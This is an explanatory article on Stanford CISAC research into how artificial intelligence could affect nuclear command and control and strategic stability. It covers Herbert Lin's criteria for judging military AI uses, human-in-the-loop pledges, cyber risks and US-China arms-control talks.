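# CISAC research on artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and strategic stability

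## CISAC and the nuclear systems that AI might enter

Nuclear-armed states depend on computers to process the radar and satellite data that would give the first sign of an attack, to help staff draw up war plans, and to carry messages between leaders and the crews who would fire the missiles. Most of these computers run programs that people wrote instruction by instruction. Artificial intelligence (AI) offers another way to program them, and scholars at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) study what might happen if armed forces used AI in their own nuclear systems or against an opponent's.

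### The centre and its people

CISAC grew out of a course on arms control that the China scholar John Lewis, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky and the law professor John Barton began teaching in 1970. According to CISAC's own short history, the three met at a campus teach-in during the Vietnam War and found that students knew little about war or about how governments make security policy. With Ford Foundation money, the course grew into a programme, which became the Center for International Security and Arms Control in 1983. The centre took its present name in 1998, by which time its researchers were also studying civil wars, peacekeeping and the safeguarding of nuclear weapons.

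Two co-directors have led CISAC from the start, by custom one from the natural sciences or engineering and one from the social sciences, according to its *Scott Sagan to Co-Lead Center for International Security and Cooperation*. The political scientist James Fearon took over the social science post on 16 September 2026, according to CISAC's *James Fearon to Co-Lead the Center for International Security and Cooperation*. The centre planned to name a second co-director in November, but its home page still listed only Fearon in early December.

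CISAC's reasons for taking up AI must partly be inferred. In a short history of the centre written in 2024 or earlier, CISAC lists cybersecurity and biosecurity among its newer subjects but doesn't mention AI. Individual scholars seem to have introduced the subject. Fearon, whose current research includes AI and the stability of nuclear deterrence, comes closest to giving a general reason when he says that international security is changing "frighteningly fast", often because technology is.

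An older reason is that people at CISAC had long studied how nuclear organisations fail. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, wrote *The Limits of Safety* (1993) about accidents and near-accidents with nuclear weapons. In one case, during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear set off an intruder alarm at a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, and the alert spread to other bases in the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, announcing that war had begun. An officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptor aircraft took off. Anyone who has spent a career studying such cases will want to know what happens when software takes over some of the officer's work. According to CISAC's page *Scott D. Sagan*, he was co-director until September 2026 and remains a senior fellow at the centre.

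Herbert Lin has the most developed body of work on AI. Lin, who trained as a physicist, is a senior research scholar at CISAC and a fellow at the Hoover Institution, a separate research institute at Stanford, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Herbert Lin*. His work on AI grew out of an earlier book, *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021). Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of the New START arms treaty with Russia and later deputy secretary general of NATO, is also a research scholar at CISAC and a research fellow at Hoover, according to CISAC's *Rose Gottemoeller*. Colin Kahl, under secretary of defense for policy from 2021 to 2023, directs the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, the Stanford institute that includes CISAC. He is also faculty director of CISAC's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, according to the Freeman Spogli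 Institute's *Colin H. Kahl*.

Jacquelyn Schneider's main post at Stanford is outside CISAC. Schneider directs the Hoover Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative, which runs wargames (structured exercises in which players act as decision-makers in a simulated conflict) and collects data from them. The Hoover Institution also lists Schneider as a CISAC affiliate.

Other organisations also do such research. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an independent organisation, says it began working on AI and global stability in 2017. IST's *AI and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* also records a 2019 meeting on modernising nuclear command systems, held with the Preventive Defense Project, a Stanford group separate from CISAC.

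### The nuclear enterprise and its five command functions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) prefers to start from the whole nuclear enterprise: the explosive devices, the missiles and aircraft that deliver them, the submarines, silos and air bases that support those vehicles, the laboratories that design and maintain the stockpile, and the command systems that connect all of these. Public debate about AI and nuclear weapons tends to focus on whether a machine might one day "push the button", which Lin calls a caricature because nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch. For a seminar at the centre, announced in CISAC's *AI and the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2025), Lin extended the term "nuclear enterprise" to include the links between these components and AI in systems that people do not usually associate with nuclear weapons.

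Within the nuclear enterprise, nuclear command and control (NC2) is the people, procedures and policies by which leaders direct nuclear forces. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the computers, sensors and communication links that NC2 runs on. The distinction matters here because a state can buy new NC3 equipment without anyone deciding to change how NC2 works. Lin (2025) divides NC2 into five functions in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the slides for a November talk.

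| Function | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Force management | Keeping continuous control over nuclear forces in peacetime and in crises, including the safety and security of the weapons |
| Situation monitoring | Watching adversaries, world events and the readiness of one's own forces, around the clock |
| Planning | Writing and updating operational plans for deploying or using nuclear weapons |
| Decision-making | Assessing, reviewing and consulting about whether to use or move nuclear weapons |
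| Force direction | Preparing, sending and authenticating the orders that carry out a decision, including orders to stop or to disable weapons |

The first three go on every day. The last two take place when leaders must decide whether to use or move the weapons, so most of an NC2 organisation's work in an ordinary year is unrelated to launching them.

AI could contribute to each of these functions. It could help with force management by predicting when components will fail, with monitoring by combining readings from many sensors, and with planning by finding the best flight path for a cruise missile. For decision-making, it could offer commanders possible courses of action. In force direction, it might shorten the interval between sending a launch order and firing, but Lin considers that benefit marginal at best. How any particular country actually uses AI in its NC2 is not public, which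 limits what outside scholars can write about the subject.

The kind of AI at issue is mostly machine learning, in which a program learns from examples rather than following steps that a person wrote out. During training, the program adjusts its parameters, a large set of internal numbers, until they capture patterns in the examples. It then applies those numbers to new cases, a step called inference. For example, a system trained on past radar returns might label a new return as an aircraft or a flock of birds. Two consequences matter for nuclear forces. First, a person who inspects the parameters generally cannot find a rule that explains why the system chose one label over the other. Second, the results depend on the examples, which hardly exist for nuclear crises. Harold Trinkunas, CISAC's deputy director, and Lin make the second point in their *Introduction* (2026) to a journal issue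 on emerging technologies and strategic stability. Developers may have to fill the gap with data from simulations and wargames, which introduces its own errors.

### From warning to launch

If an adversary fired missiles at the United States, satellites and radars would detect signs of the attack, and computers would use the signals to work out what was coming and from where. Machines do nearly all the work up to this point. People on watch then have to judge whether that assessment is correct.

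That judgement can depend on knowledge that no sensor supplies. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into a working American NC2 computer, and the computer reported an attack. A realistic training tape reproduces the data that sensors would send in a real attack, so Lin argues that an AI integrating all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the exercise for war. A person or program had to know about the tape to see the error. The argument is sound, but it depends on what the designers connect to the system, since software with access to a log of current exercises would have had some chance of catching the mistake.

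If the warning passes this check, it goes to the president. Briefers explain how likely nuclear weapons would be to achieve the country's objectives, and the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications of using them, according to the US Department of Defense. The president weighs the advice of the secretary of defense and senior commanders and may consult allies. People hold these discussions over NC3 links, but much of the information they discuss reaches them through computers.

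After the president decides to launch, staff prepare the order, communication systems transmit it, and people at the receiving end authenticate it by checking that it came from someone entitled to give it. A crew fires only after this check. Lin writes that no known arrangement lets a leader ignite the missile engines directly by pressing a button. The human chain of command must get a genuine order through to the launch crews and also stop a launch when no genuine order exists, and these two jobs are in tension.

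AI could therefore shape the outcome long before anyone makes the decision. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, a critique from outside Stanford, emphasizes this early influence and warns that AI spread across NC2 and NC3 may give leaders false confidence in what they think they know. Lin shares this concern. If software handled every step from the satellite to the recommendation on the president's screen, a person would still make the choice, but could base it only on what the software had supplied.

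### Automation bias, launch on warning and stability

Automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a computer's output, makes that situation worse. A watch officer shows this bias by passing an alarm upward after seeing an attack on the screen, without telephoning the radar station. The officer at Volk airfield in 1962 did the opposite. Trinkunas and Lin point out that trust in a new technology tends to fluctuate, so leaders may also dismiss a correct warning because they have not yet learned to rely on the system that produced it. Training people to be suspicious of machines would therefore not solve the problem.

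The danger from a false alarm depends heavily on how quickly leaders feel they must act. Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy weapon has detonated. A country whose missiles sit in silos at locations the enemy knows may lose them if its leaders wait for proof, but firing because of a mistaken report would start a nuclear war. In Lin's view, AI might resolve conflicting signals faster, but under some circumstances it might also make erroneous signs of attack more likely.

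Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A country that has it has less reason to launch its weapons quickly. The standard example is the missile submarine, which can survive an attack because it is hard to find in the open ocean. Gottemoeller (2021), in *The Standstill Conundrum*, warns that new sensors and the analysis of very large data sets may expose both submarines and mobile land-based missiles.

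That would threaten strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first, even in a crisis. Two rivals with well-hidden submarines are stable in this sense because whichever attacked first would still suffer retaliation. If one side's submarines could be found, the other may begin to think that a first strike could disarm it. The exposed side can foresee this and may decide to fire early. Trinkunas and Lin define stability in terms of rational incentives to escalate, but they doubt that leaders under pressure reason that way, so a balance that meets the definition may be less stable when the people in charge are tired and frightened.

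### How the research divides

Lin sorts the questions about AI and nuclear weapons by who is using the AI and what others might do about it:

- A state's own use. Lin calls the danger here operational risk: a state puts AI into its own nuclear systems and the AI fails, or people misuse it. This is the part that Lin has worked out furthest, down to criteria for telling safer uses from more dangerous ones.
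- An adversary's use. An opponent might employ AI to interfere with NC2 or NC3, to feed disinformation to decision-makers, or to make the other side's nuclear forces easier to destroy or less effective. Gottemoeller's concern about submarines belongs here. So does Lin's *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (2026), which deals with language models that can produce text, and increasingly images and video, in enormous volume.
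- Allied use, meaning the effect of an ally's AI on allied forces. Lin gives this a single line in the slides, with no example.
- Arms control, which is really two questions. One is whether states could agree to limit military AI. The other is what AI does to the older business of limiting nuclear weapons.
- Proliferation and arms racing, as more states acquire military AI or hurry to keep up with rivals.

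The division matters because the risks have different remedies. A government can deal with the first risk largely by restraint at home. It cannot stop an adversary from building better submarine detectors except by agreement, though it can look for new ways to hide its submarines.

Lin imagines a state that lets an AI launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If the enemy also relies on those satellites for its nuclear forces, it may take the attack as the start of a nuclear war. The AI is part of the attacking state's forces but not its NC2, so a review limited to nuclear command systems would miss it.

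## How cyber operations and AI could unsettle deterrence between rivals

Cyber operations can threaten deterrence even without AI. *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2021) describes two ways this might happen. An adversary could hack American computers so that a properly authorised launch fails, for instance by stopping the order to retaliate from reaching the crews. Or an adversary could break in for some other purpose, and the United States could mistake the intrusion for an attack on its nuclear forces. That would be inadvertent escalation, in which an act makes a conflict more dangerous without being meant to. Lin adds that terrorists could stage an intrusion under another country's name to provoke a nuclear response. A government that treats every intrusion as an attack may protect its ability to retaliate, but it also becomes more likely to misread an intrusion.

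### Failed launches and misread intrusions

The evidence that hackers could stop a launch comes mainly from tests of American weapons in general. Lin lists 2018 findings from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Defense Department testers took an hour to get into one weapons system and a day to gain full control of it. One team displayed a message on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Operators sometimes noticed the testers but did nothing.

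These tests don't measure the security of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In a companion article, *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, Lin reports that many senior officers consider the cyber threat to today's NC3 "fairly minimal". The current system's parts communicate over dedicated lines and have few outside connections. The planned replacement will be a network that uses internet protocols and shares data with conventional forces, so isolation will protect it less.

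A misread intrusion is harder to guard against. During a limited conventional war, the United States might find Russian code inside its NC3. Russia may only want to confirm that Washington is not preparing to use nuclear weapons, but American officials cannot see that purpose, because spying and sabotage begin with the same break-in and the code may do nothing visible until someone activates it. Lin concludes that the victim cannot know the intruder's intentions in advance, and that a worst-case assessment would treat the break-in as the start of an attack. The first claim is a little too strong, since defenders who recover the code can sometimes work out what it does, but an intruder who keeps access can load different code later.

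The president could then wait and risk losing the links that carry a launch order, or raise the alert level to protect the force. But a higher alert would look like preparation for nuclear war to Russian spies still inside the system, who broke in to look for signs of it. The two governments could frighten each other into escalating even if both had their facts right.

The need for secrecy also makes deterrence harder. A state can deter a rival by displaying a new missile, but if it reveals a way into the rival's network, the rival will close it. Lin imagines a crisis in which one country has secretly penetrated the other's nuclear enterprise. Neither will back down, because the intruder knows it has the upper hand and the victim believes it is as strong as ever. If the intruder instead reveals malware on a few of the victim's missiles or aircraft and claims to have planted more, the victim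 cannot tell how much of the claim is bluff.

### Why more functions mean less security

Lin generally attributes these weaknesses to complexity. Every function that designers add to a computer system needs more code, connections and users, and each of these can introduce a flaw. Commanders want the functions and rarely want security for its own sake, so the functions usually take priority. Lin told the Hoover Institution in an interview that, as far as he could tell, nobody in government had considered simplifying the systems to make them safer.

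Lin wants designers to start from the minimum that nuclear operations need. A bomber crew, for example, might manage without a link for reporting damage or receiving new targets in flight. Lin would keep the sensors that prevent a weapon from exploding until it has gone through the physical conditions of a real delivery, even though they add complexity. Lin would also build an independent backup for the core functions. The old and new NC3 systems would run side by side for years so that their outputs could be compared, because only the old system has had its faults found and fixed over decades.

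The armed forces cannot simply keep their existing NC3, which General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2019 would be of questionable use in about a decade. Lin accepts that sharing systems between nuclear and conventional forces has real advantages. An early-warning satellite that detects intercontinental missiles can also detect the shorter-range missiles of a conventional war, and buying separate satellites for each job would cost far more. But an opponent who attacks a shared system to weaken conventional forces will also appear to be attacking nuclear forces, a problem specialists call entanglement.

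### Satellites and the Aegis missile

An AI with authority to attack satellites would raise the same entanglement problem as Lin's cyber scenarios, in which Russia or China interferes with American early-warning or communications satellites to win a conventional battle and Washington fears for its nuclear forces. If software chose the targets, the other side would have the same fear, but there might be no officer to consider what else a satellite does. For cyber operations, Lin proposed that war plans include a written assessment of how an adversary might mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one. Planners could similarly list satellites that an AI must never attack, although this would protect only satellites whose nuclear role they knew about.

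In Lin's other example, China could mistake the launch of an American interceptor for an attack on a satellite. Aegis, a highly automated American naval combat system, can fire the SM-3, an interceptor built to destroy ballistic missiles. In February 2008 the US Navy used an SM-3 to shoot down a satellite. According to Lin, the missile's only modifications were new software and added instruments. Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, is now integrating AI into it, and the United States has made no pledge to keep a person involved in anti-satellite operations. Lin finds it easy to imagine a Chinese early-warning satellite detecting an AI-driven SM-3 launch and China concluding that the target is in orbit. If China feared for the satellites that would warn it of a nuclear attack, it might take the launch as the start of such an attack.

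China could misread a missile launch whether AI or a ship's captain ordered it, because the missile looks the same either way. AI would matter if it fired sooner than a captain would have, or when no captain would have, and if American officials learned of the launch too late to explain it.

### Submarines and Horowitz's argument about confidence

AI could also weaken deterrence by exposing the missile submarines a country relies on for retaliation. Lin raises this danger in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, and Gottemoeller had raised it earlier.

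In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a Defense Department official from 2022 to 2024, weighs whether AI could make submarines easier to track. He notes that sensors placed in advance at chokepoints, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect passing submarines, and that algorithms could then select where to search next. A US Navy research effort called Task Force Ocean has tried to train software to track submarines better than people can.

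Most of the obstacles to tracking submarines lie outside AI. An underwater drone must be quiet enough to avoid detection and stay at sea for long periods, yet it has little room for batteries, and signals travel poorly through water. Following even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take a very large number of sensors. An attacker would also need to find all of an opponent's submarines at once, because if it could track only three of four, the fourth could still retaliate. On this evidence the oceans will not become transparent soon, although Horowitz allows that the danger to submarines grows if AI and related technologies advance faster than most experts assume.

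Leaders act on what they believe about their submarines, however. More broadly, Horowitz expects states that are sure they could retaliate after an attack to be less likely to adopt AI dangerously. Dangerous uses, such as automatic launch triggers or early warning without human checks, sacrifice reliability for speed. A confident state has little reason to do this, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of an attack may be willing to. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted than the United States.

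The submarine case supports the argument and makes its implications more worrying. If a country believed that a rival could follow its submarines, it would lose the confidence that had kept it cautious. It might adopt launch on warning, give commanders authority to fire in advance, or automate part of its response. One side's use of AI to find submarines could then lead the other to use riskier AI in its nuclear command. Lin treats a state's own use of AI as something it can manage through self-restraint, but here that restraint depends partly on what the rival does. A false belief that submarines had been found could do similar damage. Horowitz warns that in the early years of a technology, when overconfidence is common, leaders may trust AI surveillance too much and take chances in a crisis. A navy that wrongly thought it had found every submarine could therefore be more dangerous than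 one that knew it had missed some.

Horowitz concedes that Russia is a major exception to the expectation that states will avoid nuclear weapons they control less closely. It has a large nuclear force, yet it has pursued Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo that could in theory wait for years near an enemy's coast. He attributes this to Russia's view that its conventional forces are inferior, which leads it to rely more heavily on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, which by most accounts looked for a reply from the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack and, if none came, passed launch authority to local commanders. Soviet submarines could have survived an attack, but they needed an order to fire. Confidence in a second strike therefore depends on command links as well as hidden weapons, and an intrusion into nuclear command, control and communications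 (NC3) could damage that confidence as badly as a new sonar could. Horowitz says nobody yet has the evidence to settle how AI affects stability.

### Lin's case against verification

If a rival's AI is the threat, the obvious remedy is for both sides to give it up. Lin thinks this very unlikely, for reasons that build on one another:

1. The danger comes from AI that would help an adversary carry out a successful first strike, so the adversary has to refrain from deploying it.
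2. Every nuclear-armed rival has the same fear, so they would all have to refrain together.
3. In past nuclear arms control, a state could generally see what the other side had promised to limit. Satellites photographed silos and submarines under construction and observed missile tests.
4. Satellites cannot see AI. Civilian needs drive most of its development, which happens indoors.
5. Inspectors inside the building would do little better. They would have to view the code actually running on each computer, and a determined cheat can disguise what code is for.
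6. AI is useful in civilian life and in war, so a state that kept its promise while others cheated would lose a great deal.

Lin concludes that states should not rely on mutual promises to keep AI out of their nuclear enterprises. He adds that Russian and Western views of what counts as AI differ so widely that even the text of a treaty would be hard to agree on.

The argument is strongest on inspections, and machine learning reinforces that point because an inspector with full access to a model's parameters still could not tell from them what the model is for. The argument is weaker if it is meant to show that no agreement can reduce the threat. AI needs sensors to find a submarine and a weapon to destroy a satellite, and outsiders can sometimes observe such equipment or the tests it requires.

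Lin's more modest proposals include limits on anti-satellite weapons, weapons that strike the ground from space, and submarine-launched missiles on depressed trajectories, which are flatter and reach their targets sooner. Leaders would then have more time to decide and less reason to hand work to AI. The 2008 satellite shootdown shows why limits on anti-satellite weapons would be hard to police, since a navy can turn a permitted missile-defence interceptor into such a weapon largely by changing its software. A ban on destroying satellites in tests would be easier to police, because anyone with tracking radar can see the debris. Lin also thinks rivals could share their concerns, explain to each other what they mean by terms such as AI, and promise in principle to keep people in charge. In his earlier cyber work, he recommended reliable communication between nuclear adversaries and observed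 that giving up launch on warning would allow time to check for computer failure but would make the deterrent somewhat less credible.

### The case for agreements

Perry World House (2026), a University of Pennsylvania institute that Horowitz directs, takes a more hopeful view in a paper published in November, which starts from the poor state of ordinary arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and in May the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their review conference without agreement. But concern about AI has created some momentum for cooperation, so agreements may be easier to reach on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field.

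The paper also disputes two common objections. Fast technical change matters less than it seems, because armed forces take years to adopt new tools. AI's commercial origins, which Lin counts as an obstacle, could help because companies already publish some of their standards and testing methods, and a treaty can refer to those more easily than to secret military programmes.

Public standards would give negotiators a shared vocabulary, but they would not show whether a rival's classified system met them, so Lin's verification problem remains. Perry World House is launching a project to identify measures that Beijing and Washington might accept. Until it identifies them, its case rests more on political opportunity than on a way to verify compliance.

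Horowitz's own proposals rely less on verification. They are confidence-building measures, such as notifications and rules of conduct, which reduce the risk of accidental war without necessarily limiting weapons. He suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies exchanged information to avoid misunderstandings. Such an agreement would suit the Aegis case well, at least in peacetime. Horowitz thinks states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear first strike may be the least willing to pledge to keep people in control of launches, and these are also the states most tempted by automation.

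The United States issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Horowitz reports that sixty countries have endorsed it and credits it with starting to create shared norms. Lin points out that each state decides for itself what the declaration's key words mean, including "responsible", "appropriate" and "auditable". Both can be right, since vague wording makes a declaration easier to endorse and harder to violate. In 2026 China and the United States both declined to join a separate declaration at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

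### Track II talks between American and Chinese experts

Experts have tried to define such words more precisely in track II talks, which are unofficial meetings between people who may later advise their governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a series on AI and national security since October 2019. Kahl led the American delegation and described its work in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The talks are not a CISAC project.

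By January 2025 the two teams had met eleven times. They found early on that they lacked shared definitions, so each side wrote its own glossary of AI terms for publication alongside the other's. Brookings added nine terms to its *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) in March 2025 and one in January 2026. The participants also agreed that people should control nuclear launch decisions, a principle that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed in November 2024. Kahl expressed pride in this, but the timing does not prove that the talks led to the endorsement, because the United States had already made a similar pledge on its own in 2022. The Chinese participant Xiao Qian said that tension between the two countries had limited progress.

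*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reported that two participants went further in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of meaningful human control. Under that standard, a person has the information, time and authority to judge. Without a shared definition, the two countries could use the same words for very different degrees of automation.

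A hotline could help after an accidental launch or a runaway cyber operation if the other side answers. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that China would. Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023, and Freeman expects Beijing to take days to settle on a response in a crisis. A hotline would also do little in the case Lin describes, where a government misreads a rival's intrusion. The rival is unlikely to call to explain that it is only spying, and the government would have little reason to believe it.

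The US and Chinese governments have since taken up part of the idea. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for an incident line before Donald Trump and Xi's September summit in Washington, which ended without a formal AI agreement. By November the two governments were moving ahead with a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

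### How far the nuclear analogy goes

People on several sides of this debate draw on nuclear history. Chris Meserole, who helped found the Brookings talks, thought AI was very different from nuclear weapons in many ways but hoped that norms would spread as non-proliferation norms had, from two leading powers to everyone else. Lin rejects the comparison for verification.

Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack object to comparing the harm AI might do with that of a nuclear attack. Their essay *Today’s AI Threat* (2024), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and also by CISAC, responds to a 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI researchers and other leading figures ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think this invites people to picture one sudden catastrophe, and that such all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous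 parts of the nuclear arms race. They prefer the analogy of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and the damage spreads unpredictably through climate and harvests. In their view, AI is already disrupting societies in a similarly diffuse way, through disinformation, polarisation and synthetic media.

The analogy comes from work on AI in society at large and applies only partly to nuclear forces. It fits the submarine case, because better sensors and software would erode a country's confidence over years, with no single disaster. But in the Aegis case, a government might have only minutes to decide what a launch meant.

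## Which uses of AI in nuclear forces are acceptable

A government has more control over the AI in its own nuclear forces than over a rival's, so Lin's practical advice is mostly about a state's own choices. Lin considers it harmless to use AI to spell-check emails at US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, and absurd to give ChatGPT the launch codes. Most serious proposals fall between these extremes, and Lin argues that officials must judge them function by function. Many uses would be harmless or would strengthen human control, but a few could be catastrophic, and nobody yet knows enough to judge some others.

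### What a human in the loop guarantees

The usual safeguard is a promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person takes part in the decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin quotes pledges from four countries:

- The United States (2022) promised a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use.
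- Britain (2022) promised to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" however it used AI.
- France (2022), in a joint paper with Britain and the United States, promised "human control and involvement" in the actions that inform and carry out such decisions.
- China (2024) reported that Xi and Biden had stressed the need for "human control, instead of AI", over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

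Lin points out that a fully automated chain ending in one confident recommendation would still keep a human in the loop, because a leader could accept or reject the recommendation. But the leader would have no other information to judge it by, and automation bias would encourage agreement.

China's statement would allow this, since it covers only the decision. The wording that the United States, Britain and France share also covers the actions that inform a decision, so a chain with no people in it would seem to break it. But Lin points out that nobody has settled whether "the loop" includes assessing early warnings or recommending targets. A government could also keep to the wording by having an officer approve each step on a screen, without giving the officer the time or data to disagree.

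Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" because they at least direct attention to what the person does. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, Russia opposes using that phrase in international agreements because it has no clear legal definition, but says that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. The Trump administration renewed the American pledge in May 2026, again without defining "in the loop".

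American law has a similar gap. In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in executing a president's nuclear decisions. The policy covers the steps after a decision but not the information that leads to it. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning.

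In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act that would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the act, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee. Even if the Senate's ban became law, it would permit the chain that Lin imagines, because a person makes the final decision in that chain.

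Human decision-makers have already come close to acting on bad information from AI, though not in a nuclear system. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) retells a CNN report that during the 2026 war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship they believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the mistake. CNN did not establish exactly how the analyst used the AI, so it is unclear which tool or habit was at fault. Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers had always failed to explain how uncertain their sources were. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

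### The training tape of 1979

Lin's main historical example is the training tape that caused the false alarm of November 1979. An AI that combined sensor data would have been especially likely to classify the simulated attack as real, because the simulated reports would agree with one another. Adding sensors would not help if the tape simulated their reports too.

Lin presents this as a problem AI cannot fix, but an officer who saw only the same data would also be fooled. Even software with access to a log of exercises might miss a tape that someone had loaded by accident. A separate line to each radar, which the computer running the tape could not alter, would be a better check.

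AI may help more with other kinds of false alarm. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect unusual readings from a failing sensor. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so such software could be valuable. It would still not detect a realistic training tape, because the speeds and signatures would look right. Agahi also doubts that AI would understand enough of the political context to tell whether a real launch was a threat.

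### Why nuclear posture matters

Lin warns against judging AI in nuclear command without considering the country's nuclear posture, which includes its forces, command arrangements, doctrine and strategic priorities. A false alarm from the same AI is far more dangerous in a country that plans to launch silo-based missiles on warning than in one that can rely on hidden submarines and wait.

A government could therefore make its warning software less dangerous without changing the software. Lin observes that scrapping silo-based missiles would remove the need to launch them on warning, but takes no position on whether the United States should do so. The country would then depend more on its submarines, which would leave it worse off if a rival had learned to find them. The danger is also greater if leaders have authorized commanders in advance to fire, because fewer people could then stop a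 false warning from leading to a launch.

Nuclear postures can also change. The Arms Control Association reports that, according to the Pentagon, China is making progress towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which amounts to launch on warning. The Pentagon also says, according to the same report, that China test-launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024. If China adopts launch on warning, an AI warning system that was tolerable when its leaders planned to wait before retaliating could become dangerous.

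### Lin's six criteria

To help officials compare possible uses of AI, Lin offers six criteria. Meeting any of them lowers the risk:

1. Low stakes. Mistakes do little harm, as with most errors in predicting when parts need replacing.
2. Commercial precedent. Companies already do something similar, such as planning efficient routes, so the armed forces can learn from their experience.
3. Time for review. People can examine the output before acting on it. They can do this when AI helps choose targets in advance, but not when it chooses them in real time.
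4. A checkable answer. People can compare the output with the facts, which is easier for the position of a missile than for an enemy's intentions.
5. Separability. Operators can turn off the AI and the rest of the system will keep working.
6. A remedy for failure. An independent safeguard can detect and limit the worst outcomes, for example by disabling a missile after an accidental launch.

In October 2025 Lin applied the criteria to the five NC2 functions in a "strawman assessment", the slides' term for a first draft for others to criticise.

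| Criterion | Force management | Situation monitoring | Planning | Decision-making | Force direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Commercial precedent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but | Yes |
| Time for review | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A checkable answer | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Separability | Yes | Depends | Sometimes | No | No |
| A remedy for failure | Yes | Depends | Yes | No | No |
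| Lin's total | 6 | About 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The totals are a problem for the method because they give every criterion the same weight. Lin writes that a use is more likely to make sense the more criteria it meets, but also calls the criteria incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit. Warning software would score four if it resembled a commercial product, allowed time for review, gave checkable answers and could be turned off, even if a rare failure could start a war that nothing could stop. A low-stakes office tool with no commercial equivalent and no clear right answer would also score four if people had time to review its work, could turn it off and could undo its mistakes. A better rule might be to reject any use that combines high stakes with no remedy, and to apply the other criteria only to the uses that remain.

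Lin's "yes" for whether situation monitoring allows time for review is also doubtful. Staff who follow an adversary's exercises over several weeks can check the software's output, but an attack warning may leave only minutes. Lin enters "no" for decision-making, yet leaders in a slow crisis may have days or weeks to deliberate. The functions are too broad for one answer each, and the right answer also depends on posture, which the table leaves out. Lin describes the five functions as only a first-level breakdown, so scoring attack warning separately from routine monitoring would be consistent with the method.

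Checkable answers raise a similar difficulty. In the slides, it is enough that people could check an answer "in principle if not in practice." In the article, Lin asks for success and failure to be readily identifiable. That is a better standard for attack warnings, because conclusive proof may arrive only when a weapon detonates.

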